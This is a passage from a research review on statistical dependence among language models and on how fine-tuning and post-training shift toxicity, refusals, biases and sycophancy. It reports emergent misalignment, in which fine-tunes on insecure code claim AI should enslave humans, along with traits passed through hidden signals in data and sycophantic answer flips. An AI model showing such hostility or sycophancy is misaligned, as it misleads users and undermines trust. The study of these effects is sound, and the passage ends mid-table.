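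For speakers and sounds, the results were much the same with the tree as with the family effects. The tree made more difference in Jäger's other example, which tested whether languages that use prefixes also tend to put prepositions before nouns. With family effects alone, the interval ran from −0.67 to 0.98, so he couldn't tell whether this held within families. With the tree, the estimate was 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62. Accounting for how observations are related can therefore strengthen the evidence for a pattern as well as weaken it.

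Applying this to language models would take some work. Branch length could be measured by the number of training steps, the amount of data, or the distance between the weights, and it isn't obvious which to use. A merge has several parents, so the tree becomes a network. Distillation passes traits between families, much as languages borrow from their neighbours, and Jäger's models leave borrowing out. A fine-tune with no declared parent looks like its own family unless someone infers its ancestry from its weights or outputs. For most studies, family-level random effects are probably the sensible default, with one model per family as the fallback when there are only a few families.

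### What lineage adds to a prediction

If fine-tunes really are partial copies of their relatives, knowing a model's relatives should help to predict its scores. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, tested this on 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the parents that their model cards declared. Their method gives each model $u$ a list of numbers $m_u$ and each question a list $x_i$, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the product of the two. It fits these lists to known results and adds a penalty,

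$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{u,v} A_{uv}\,\lVert m_u-m_v\rVert^2$$

where $A_{uv}$ is 1 if one model descends directly from the other and 0 if not. The penalty pulls the lists of parents and children together, so results from a well-tested parent improve the predictions for a child with few results.

They compared this with averaging the results of a model's relatives, and with a neural network that learns from past results and the model's architecture, size and type, but not its lineage. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores for each method.

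| Method | Descendants of Qwen2.5-7B | All models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past results with lineage penalty | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Average of relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Past results with architecture, size and type | 0.460 | 0.256 |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 7–10 percentage points, which doesn't match the gaps of 26 and 32 points between the first and last rows. The Qwen figures come from only 18 test models, so a rough 95% interval around 0.719 runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of lineage, because the winning method used the similarity between questions as well.

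The middle row is more informative about independence. Across all models, the average score of a model's relatives predicted its own score quite well, and better than the network that was given its architecture and size. So a fine-tune's score is partly redundant if you have already tested others in its family.

Among the Qwen descendants, how well the relatives' scores predicted a model's own score depended on the benchmark. The relatives' average correlated with the actual scores at 0.612 on multi-step reasoning, 0.433 on difficult science questions, and only 0.175 on instruction-following. Tamura and colleagues infer that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following much more than the other two. If they're right, $\rho$ should be lower for instruction-following, and several fine-tunes of one model would count as more separate observations there than on a test of reasoning.

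### Original models aren't independent either

Excluding third-party fine-tunes removes some closely related models from a sample, but it doesn't make the remaining models independent. König and colleagues use "family" for models that share central parts of a training recipe, which would often put a developer's releases in one family even if each had its own pretraining run. The variance shares in the refusal study imply a correlation of about 0.49 between the failure rates of two runs on one recipe. A study that tests four sizes of Qwen and nothing else from Alibaba excludes every third-party fine-tune, but may still provide much less evidence than four independent models would.

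Models from different developers also make similar errors. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures still chose the same wrong option about 40% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. That gap is much larger than the combined increase associated with sharing a company and an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across developers.

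Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a given question would coincide anyway. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. This is much less striking than 40% against 12.7%, but it is still above chance, and almost none of the pairs were siblings. Questions that are hard for every model probably account for some of the remaining agreement.

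Tieman and Markou calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling models instead of pairs, because the pairs are not separate observations. Their 38 models make 703 pairs, and each model appears in 37 of them.

Different models also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between them. Some correlation is inevitable, because a surprising outcome causes errors in everyone's forecasts, but the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

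Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, gives two likely reasons. Developers train on similar data, such as the web archive Common Crawl, and newer models learn from text that older models wrote, either because developers choose it deliberately or because they can't filter it out. Leaving out community fine-tunes changes neither the similar training data nor the use of older models' text.

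Whether shared training data matters depends on the claim. A study of today's models needs no correction, because their shared data is part of what it describes. But if the claim is about language models in general, including future ones trained on different data, the shared web text is a source of error that averaging over current models can't remove. Five original models that correlate at 0.3 with one another would count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 2.3, independent observations.

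Milička points out that researchers have mostly tested claims of the form "there is a model that can do this", for which one example is enough, even if it is a community fine-tune. Dependence between models doesn't affect such claims. It becomes a problem for claims that no model can do something, or that all of them can, because fifty fine-tunes of one model may all have failed for the same reason.

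## How much can a later fine-tune change behaviour?

Fine-tunes share many of the original model's mistakes, but they don't reliably keep its refusals or polite language. A small amount of further training can make a model more abusive or more willing to help with harmful requests, even if the new training data is harmless.

The reason lies in what the training rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the algorithm adjusts the weights $W$ to reduce the loss

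$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_W(y\mid x)$$

where $D$ is the new dataset and $p_W(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Suppose $D$ holds 15,000 ordinary questions with ordinary answers. The loss falls as those answers become more probable. It has no term for how the model responds to a request for a death threat, because the developer's examples of refusing such requests aren't in $D$. If a change to the weights improves the answers about cooking and also makes refusals less likely, nothing in the training counts against it. LoRA limits the form of the change, but it doesn't protect refusals in particular.

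This explains why earlier post-training is vulnerable, but we can't use it to predict how much of that training a given fine-tune will undo, or whether behaviour will get worse at all.

### What happened to Gemma-2B

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, made an early direct test with 28 models: four base models, six instruction-tuned models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, six fine-tunes the researchers made, and twelve community fine-tunes. Each model continued the same 2,400 prompts. The researchers drew 1,000 at random from the public collection RealToxicityPrompts, chose another 1,000 from it for severe toxicity, and added 400 about race, gender, age and religion. An automatic classifier scored each output for abuse aimed at a group.

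They made their own fine-tunes by giving each instruction-tuned model one pass of LoRA training on Dolly, a Databricks dataset of 15,000 instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. The table shows the percentage of outputs that the classifier rated toxic.

| Model | Base | Developer's instruction-tuned version | After further training on Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B (Meta) | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
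| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2B (Google) | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B (Google) | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | not released | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (Microsoft) | not released | 3.9 | 6.4 |

The developers' tuning lowered toxicity in all four cases where a base model was available for comparison. Training on Dolly raised it in five of six cases. The exception was Llama-2, where the difference was too small to distinguish from no change.

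Out of 2,400 prompts, the Gemma-2B base model gave toxic output for about 119, Google's instruction-tuned model for 26, and the researchers' Dolly fine-tune for 211. Google's tuning lowered the toxicity rate by 3.9 percentage points, and the researchers' tuning then raised it by 7.7. A study that tested only the Dolly fine-tune and called it Google's model would report eight times the toxicity of the model Google shipped. If it compared the fine-tune with the base model, it would also wrongly conclude that Google's post-training had raised the rate by 3.8 points.

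Using fine-tuned models to compare developers would also give the wrong result. As released, Google's Gemma-2B is much less toxic than Meta's Llama-2 (1.1% against 6.3%), but after both are trained on Dolly, it is more toxic (8.8% against 5.8%).

The factor of eight depends partly on the prompts, many of which the researchers chose to be provocative. On the random prompts alone, the rate rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, which is still a factor of about seven. Another reason for caution is that the researchers made only one Dolly fine-tune per parent. Judging by the names of the published models, they also appear to have started most of the fine-tunes from 4-bit copies, so rounding may have contributed to the change.

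### Forgetting, or learning from the new data?

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations and a way to tell them apart. If the models are forgetting their safety training, their toxicity should move back towards that of their base models. If they are learning patterns from the new data, different models should end up with similar toxicity rates after training on the same dataset.

Their results allow a rough check. If forgetting explains the change, each model should end near its base model's rate. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B ended within 0.6 points of theirs, but Gemma-2B went far past its base and Llama-2 stayed well below its own. If the models instead learned from the new data, they should end at similar rates. The six models started between 0.6% and 6.3% and ended between 5.8% and 8.8%, which fits this prediction better. The evidence only slightly favours learning from the new data,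 because the base models' rates are also fairly close together and both processes could be at work.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the content of the data matters. The researchers had Meta's Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly and in Alpaca, another public instruction dataset, and then fine-tuned the model on its own answers. It then complied with unsafe requests much less often than it did after training on the datasets' original answers. With the Dolly questions, after the first pass through the data, it complied slightly less often than it had before any of this fine-tuning.

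There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this. If a model's answers are random samples from its own probabilities, then at the starting weights

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_W(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\nabla_W\log p_W(y\mid x)\right]=0$$

which means that the pushes on the weights from different answers cancel out on average. Only chance imbalances remain. Answers from another source push the weights consistently in some direction, and that direction may happen to weaken refusals.

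It isn't clear whether the models in this experiment had any safety training to lose. Fraser and colleagues call their two parent models instruction-tuned, but the web addresses they give lead to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, the same base models that Brazilek and Dunn used. Base models have had no safety post-training, so if they fulfil more unsafe requests after training on Dolly, this may be because they have learned to follow instructions of any kind. The result would then be weak evidence of how easily someone can undo a developer's safety work.

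Evidence from the weights is also mixed. A method called SafeLoRA subtracts the base model's weights from the instruction-tuned model's to find the developer's change. Where a fine-tune's update departs too far from the directions of that change, SafeLoRA projects the update back onto them. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tried it on several models. For a Llama-3.1-8B model tuned on school maths, it reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point, as we would expect if part of the damage came from updates that conflicted with the developer's. But for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned on science questions, it raised harmful answers from 5.7% to 9.7%, so such conflicts can't be the whole explanation for every model.

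### The community fine-tunes

In the last part of their study, Hawkins and colleagues tested two of the most downloaded community fine-tunes of each instruction-tuned model, excluding quantised copies. An "uncensored" Llama-2 predictably gave toxic output for more prompts than its parent (10.0%, compared with 6.3%). But some results were unexpected. A Gemma-2-2B variant whose maker had tried to remove its refusals gave toxic output for only 0.8% of prompts, compared with 0.6% for its parent.

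The researchers suggest that the two makers may have used different data, but the documentation was not detailed enough to confirm this. Another possibility is that refusing requests and writing abusive text are largely separate behaviours. A model that never refuses may still continue an ordinary sentence politely. In the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, a Llama model trained on Dolly fulfilled more requests for hate speech, but the toxicity of what it wrote changed much less.

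Moxoff-Phi3Mini-ORPO, a fine-tune of Phi-3, also reached 10.0%, up from 3.5%, although its name refers only to a form of preference training. The rate for Gemma-2B rose from 1.1% to 2.4% in a customer-support version. On the severely toxic prompts, Llama-3.1 had a rate of 7.2%, while a fine-tune for Chinese had 10.2% and one for German had 5.7%.

Eight of the twelve community fine-tunes were more toxic than their parents and four were less toxic. No decrease was larger than 0.3 points, but three increases were larger than 3 points. A fine-tune's stated purpose was a poor guide to its toxicity. The sample is too small, and too dependent on download counts, to show how common such changes are among published fine-tunes. None of the twelve came with a safety evaluation that would have warned its users.

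### Repeating the same fine-tune

Knowing the parent, the data and the settings isn't enough to predict a fine-tune's safety score exactly. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their two models on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, that each fine-tune fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share in every setting. In the most extreme case, after four epochs on Dolly, one Llama fine-tune fulfilled 73% of the requests and another that differed only in its seed fulfilled 82%.

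Part of this gap comes from randomness in the answers. When the researchers gave one fine-tune the same prompt twice, it refused once and produced racist abuse the other time. Repeated testing can show whether a fine-tune really differs from its parent. But a community fine-tune normally comes from a single training run, so, as with single pretraining runs, repeated testing can't show what its dataset or method does in general.

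A larger study found that fine-tuning didn't shift safety in a consistent direction. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) made 264 fine-tunes of four instruction-tuned models, using harmless conversational data and four parameter-efficient methods, including LoRA. They dropped 29 that crashed or could no longer hold a useful conversation, and tested the other 235 on 330 harmful instructions. The share of safe answers fell by 2.58 points on average, which wasn't statistically significant.

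An average near zero can hide large changes in both directions. The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had a standard deviation of 14.8 points, compared with 5.8 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Gemma was the only parent with a significant average decline. Before any fine-tuning, the Llama model gave safe answers to 94% of the harmful instructions and the Mistral model to only 55%. Mistral AI states in its documentation that the model has no moderation mechanism. A fine-tune of that model may therefore give unsafe answers that whoever fine-tuned it did nothing to encourage.

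The fine-tuning method also made a difference. LoRA and a related method called IA³ usually kept safety stable or improved it slightly. The other two methods, which leave the weights alone and train a string of artificial tokens to put before the prompt, did more harm. Taraghi and colleagues tested all four about equally, but about 96% of the nearly 50,000 published adapters whose settings they collected from Hugging Face used LoRA. The overall average is therefore a poor estimate for published fine-tunes, and the LoRA results are more relevant.

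Those LoRA results are more reassuring than what Hawkins and colleagues found, but the two studies used different data and measures. Taraghi and colleagues trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, where the answers were written by other chat models and may have passed on some of those models' caution. Hawkins and colleagues used Dolly, where people wrote the answers. They also counted abusive continuations, whereas Taraghi and colleagues counted unsafe answers to harmful instructions. Taraghi and colleagues acknowledge that excluding the broken models may have hidden some of the worst declines. When they trained another 96 models on programming exercises, safety fell significantly compared with the parents, though it didn't differ significantly from matched conversational fine-tunes.

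### Is the model unsafe or just broken?

Safety benchmarks rely on a model being able to write a proper answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can remove this ability. They trained four instruction-tuned models on several harmless tasks, then asked the resulting models 1,840 unsafe questions. Two of the tasks require only a short answer, a letter for ARC and "True" or "False" for BoolQ. Some models learned to use these formats for everything. A Llama model tuned on BoolQ answered "FALSE" when asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder.

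A one-letter answer gives no help with a crime, but the automatic judges had trouble with such answers. Llama Guard, a model from Meta that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, rated many of them as unsafe. It rated 27.0% of answers from the original four-billion-parameter Qwen model as harmful, compared with 48.7% after training on ARC, a set of science questions, and 5.2% after training on BoolQ, a set of reading exercises. These differences probably arose because both fine-tuned models had partly lost the ability to answer freely and Llama Guard was reacting to the format of their answers rather than to a change in how harmful they were.

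Checking accuracy on the new task wouldn't reveal the problem, since the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 78% to 87% on ARC and from 87% to 90% on BoolQ. Evaluators have to check whether the model still writes coherently when it answers the safety questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. In their tests, Llama Guard's harmfulness ratings tended to rise with perplexity.

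Incoherence probably doesn't explain the result for Gemma-2B, because a stray letter wouldn't trigger a classifier for abusive language. But a community fine-tune could score low on toxicity just because it writes very little.

Even when a fine-tuned model gives coherent answers, its measured safety can depend on the benchmark and the judge. A Llama-3.1-8B model tuned on school maths looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of unsafe prompts. For a small Llama model tuned on Alpaca, the share of answers that Llama Guard rated as harmful fell during training, while the share that a different judge rated as complying with the request rose. A claim that a fine-tune is "less safe" than the original model should therefore name both.

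### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data can change a model's behaviour in areas the data never mentions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, without explanation. (GPT-4o isn't an open model, but OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it.) As intended, the fine-tune wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its output also included claims that AI should enslave humans, and harmful advice in reply to innocent questions. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

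They measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions and used another copy of GPT-4o to judge the answers. The fine-tune gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tune of the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for fine-tunes of weaker models.

In control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore think the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not just their content. They also tested models trained to accept harmful requests, which complied with them but weren't broadly hostile. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so a benchmark that measures only refusals could miss emergent misalignment.

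The 20% figure should be read with some caution because the researchers picked the eight questions for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models, using 240 unfinished sentences that don't invite a harmful ending. For each open model, they trained one version on insecure code and one on secure code, with two random seeds, and counted only the difference between the versions as emergent misalignment.

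Emergent misalignment after training on insecure code reappeared in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, showed it with both seeds. Three others showed it with one. Model size correlated with the strength of the effect at 0.67. The apparent size threshold may be specific to insecure code. According to Betley and colleagues, other researchers have found emergent misalignment at rates of up to 40% in chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

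Studies conflict on whether the parent's safety training makes emergent misalignment more likely. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats the effect as an erosion of that training. In support of this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, though a higher starting score also leaves more room for decline. They also found a larger effect in the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 than in its base model. Betley and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where fine-tunes of the base model gave more misaligned answers than fine-tunes of the instruction-tuned version. But the fine-tuned base model replied to every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a programming task, and they warn that insecure code and misalignment are hard to separate there. Both comparisons found some misalignment in fine-tuned base models,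 so erosion of the developer's post-training can't be the whole cause.

The two teams also disagree about timing. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the open models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so stopping early would usually prevent it. Betley and colleagues found that their model kept improving at the task after misalignment began to rise, and they doubt that stopping early would be enough. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right, two people could train the same parent on the same data and get very different models because one trained for longer.

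Small features of the data can also affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), training on a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this was due to answer length. With lengths equalised, further training could move the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

It is also hard to tell from a single rate what kind of misbehaviour a fine-tune has acquired. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. Models with similar overall rates often had different problems. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same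 prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. This is strong evidence that the answers in the training data caused the change. However, the researchers trained each model only once per dataset, so they can't say how much the mix of problems varies between runs.

Reading the training data won't always reveal how a fine-tune will change a model's behaviour. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned fine-tune of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned. Someone who fine-tunes a model on another model's outputs could therefore pass on a trait that neither they nor the original developer had noticed.

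## What does comparing a developer's base and instruction-tuned models show?

A developer's post-training is itself a fine-tune of the base model, so researchers can measure its effect in the same way as a third party's. If $y(W)$ is some behaviour of a model with weights $W$, such as how often it writes toxic text, comparing the two released models estimates

$$\delta = y(W_{\text{base}}+\Delta_{\text{developer}}) - y(W_{\text{base}})$$

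For the toxicity of Gemma-2B, $\delta$ was −3.9 percentage points, and no third party can be responsible for any of it.

However, $\delta$ combines the effects of everything the developer did after pretraining, so it doesn't show which stage of training mattered. It also describes only one kind of post-training applied to one pretraining run. Another developer's tuning of the same base model might have changed the behaviour in the opposite direction, and the same post-training might have had a different effect on another base model. Testing these possibilities requires making models that neither developer released.

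### Exchanging the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compares base and instruction-tuned models to find out where their cognitive biases come from. These biases are systematic errors of judgement, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The researchers used OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B because both have public training data and recipes. The Allen Institute had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and Google had tuned T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks.

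They measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, one version asks how much to allocate to some purpose, and the other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, where a positive score indicates the expected bias and 0 indicates no systematic effect. The table shows three scores for the models the developers released.

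| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty effect (overvaluing a sure outcome) | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Belief bias means judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. The base models have almost none of the biases, so these pairs alone would lead one to conclude that post-training created them. But belief bias on valid arguments fell in OLMo and rose in T5, and the pairs can't show whether the instruction data or the base models caused that difference.

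Itzhak and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, producing twelve models. To save computing power, they used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2. They checked that their settings recovered at least 85% of the MMLU gain from the developers' own tuning.

For certain biases, the score was near zero with one random seed and much higher with another. Averaged over three seeds, the scores correlated with those of the developers' tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Repeating a developer's tuning with public data therefore only roughly reproduced the tuned model's pattern of biases, though the use of LoRA and the smaller Flan dataset may partly explain the mismatch.

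Exchanging the datasets gave a clearer result. On the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments, most models fine-tuned from OLMo scored negative and most fine-tuned from T5 scored positive, whichever dataset was used. Pretraining apparently did much to determine the direction of these biases, even though the base models barely showed them. So a score near zero in a base model doesn't rule out that pretraining influenced the biases that appear after fine-tuning.

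To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with different bases were on average 12% further apart than models with the same base, while models with different instruction data were only 4% further apart than models with the same data. The researchers also used an algorithm to sort the models into two groups based on more detailed scores, without giving it any information about how the models were made. The groups matched the base models with two exceptions.

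Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. Their evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the base model mattered more than the choice between these two instruction datasets. The groups overlap heavily, and the instruction data had a statistically significant effect on the detailed scores too. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture and size, so the effect of "pretraining" includes those differences. More extreme fine-tuning data, such as the insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, might well have outweighed the choice of base.

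Community fine-tunes, which a study restricted to original models couldn't have used, helped with some of these problems. People had already trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 and on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, updating all the weights instead of using LoRA. These two base models are also much more alike than T5 and OLMo. The fine-tunes again grouped by base model, though there were only six.

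### Does post-training make models less like people?

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, written out as text. In one experiment, participants decided whether strings of letters were English words, and one of them wrongly rejected "seaplane". A model scores well if it gives such responses a high probability. For $N$ human responses $r_i$, each following a transcript $c_i$, the score is the negative log-likelihood

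$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_W(r_i\mid c_i)$$

where lower is better.

In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 series, the base model fit people's answers better than its post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. Binz and colleagues also found that the post-trained models' most probable answers matched people's less often than the base models' did. The worse fit therefore can't be explained only by post-trained models being more certain of their answers, which would lower their score whenever people vary but wouldn't make their most probable answers match less often.

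The gap for instruction-tuned models also grew with each Qwen generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the newer instruction-tuned models aren't necessarily worse at predicting people than the older ones.

The paper's title is too broad as a statement about all post-training. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a third-party fine-tune of a Llama model trained on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset. On tasks outside its training data, its fit improved by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). Post-training can therefore make a model more like people if that is its purpose. The base-to-instruct comparisons show how Alibaba, Meta and the Allen Institute changed their own models through their post-training choices.

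These results are compatible with those for T5, where tuning strengthened all three human-like biases in the table. A model may show a bias more strongly than people do, which makes it worse at predicting people.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, which could be a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, a set of wrongly answered examples, or a fake earlier answer from the model. The study counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue and chose the suggested wrong answer with it.

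| Family | Flips, base | Flips, instruction-tuned (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

In four families, nearly all the flips appeared after post-training. The counts exaggerate this somewhat, because a model can flip only on questions it first gets right, and base models may get fewer right in this format. Gupta and colleagues report that the OLMo-2 base model flipped on 5.3% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. That rate is about 11 times the base model's, whereas the final model's flip count is about 26 times the base model's.

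A base model might also register a cue without acting on it. To test this, the researchers tried to predict from a base model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading a prompt) on which questions a cue would flip its instruction-tuned version's answer. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Flipped questions may simply be harder, so they subtracted the AUROC they got from the same questions without cues. In the four families other than Qwen, the difference was 0.17 for a user's explicit suggestion and averaged 0.03 for five other cues. The base models therefore registered explicit suggestions to some extent, but hardly registered the other cues.

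In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that respond to such suggestions. Attention heads move information from one position in a text to another. The researchers ran the model on a question with a user's wrong opinion and again without it, then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second. If this restored much of the model's preference for the right answer, the head had helped pass on the opinion. In the instruction-tuned model, a few heads in earlier layers carried the opinion, and other heads in later layers retrieved the answer.

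Most of these heads already had a similar function in the base model. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same in both versions. On a scale where 1 means full recovery of the original preference, the instruction-tuned model's top opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The retrieval heads barely changed, at 0.118 and 0.117. So Meta's post-training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism rather than built a new one.

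This is consistent with the finding that base models rarely flip. Chen and colleagues could compare the heads only on questions where both versions gave in to the wrong answer, so their result shows how the base model gives in but doesn't measure how often it does.

### The two models may need different prompts

During post-training, a model learns a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. A base model may never have learned what these markers mean, so researchers comparing the two must choose between giving both models the same prompt and giving each one a prompt that suits it.

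Gupta and colleagues gave the base and instruction-tuned models byte-identical prompts, so only the weights differed, but the unfamiliar layout may have contributed to the base models' low flip counts. Chen and colleagues instead gave the base model plain text. They also replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", because a base model has no settled convention about who "I" is. They tested the instruction-tuned model with the new wording too, but kept its chat template, so the prompts still differed in format. A base model may also repeat "(B)" only because text often repeats itself. Some evidence against this explanation is that the instruction-tuned model's opinion heads responded even when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words.

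In other studies the difference in prompts is larger. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts and compared the style of the continuations with the originals. The base models simply continued the text, but the instruction-tuned models tended to summarise it, rate it or answer questions in it, so the researchers had to tell them to continue in the same style. Any difference between the base and instruction-tuned models' results could come partly from that instruction.

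In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B questions such as what fascinates them. Words like "consciousness" and "existence" each appeared in 25–34% of the instruction-tuned model's answers, but in less than about 9% of the base model's. The base model received plain prompts, and the researchers warn that their comparison mixes the effects of post-training and prompt format.

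It is often possible to separate the two. If $y(W,f)$ is the behaviour of a model with weights $W$ and prompt format $f$, the difference between the models in their usual formats is

$$y(W_{\text{inst}},\text{chat})-y(W_{\text{base}},\text{plain}) = \big[y(W_{\text{inst}},\text{chat})-y(W_{\text{inst}},\text{plain})\big]+\big[y(W_{\text{inst}},\text{plain})-y(W_{\text{base}},\text{plain})\big]$$

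When the instruction-tuned model is tested with its chat template and the base model with plain text, the difference between their results combines the effect of the template with the effect of the change in weights. Instruction-tuned models can usually read plain text, so a researcher can separate the two effects by testing that model again without the template. The template should stay in the comparison if the claim is about the product, because people use the model with it, but a claim about what post-training did to the weights should rest on the comparison in which both models read plain text.

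### Base models that have already seen instructions

Qwen2.5-7B is the exception in the table of flips. Its base model followed misleading cues more often than the instruction-tuned version did, which suggests that Alibaba's post-training made the model less likely to follow such cues, while other developers' post-training had the opposite effect.

The pretraining data may explain this. According to Gupta and colleagues, Alibaba wrote in its Qwen2.5 technical report that it used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter and balance this data, and to write some of it. If so, the base model could have learned some of an assistant's habits before any post-training. Gupta and colleagues say their comparison can't test this.

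Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, goes further and says Qwen2.5's pretraining included instruction data directly. He compared seven pairs of models on how easily he could make them explain things by analogy. For each model, he took the average activations for prompts that ask for an analogy and subtracted those for prompts that ask for a literal explanation. He added this difference to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for analogy, fluency and following the request, and Xu took the harmonic mean of the ratings.

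| Family | Score, base models | Score, instruction-tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- |
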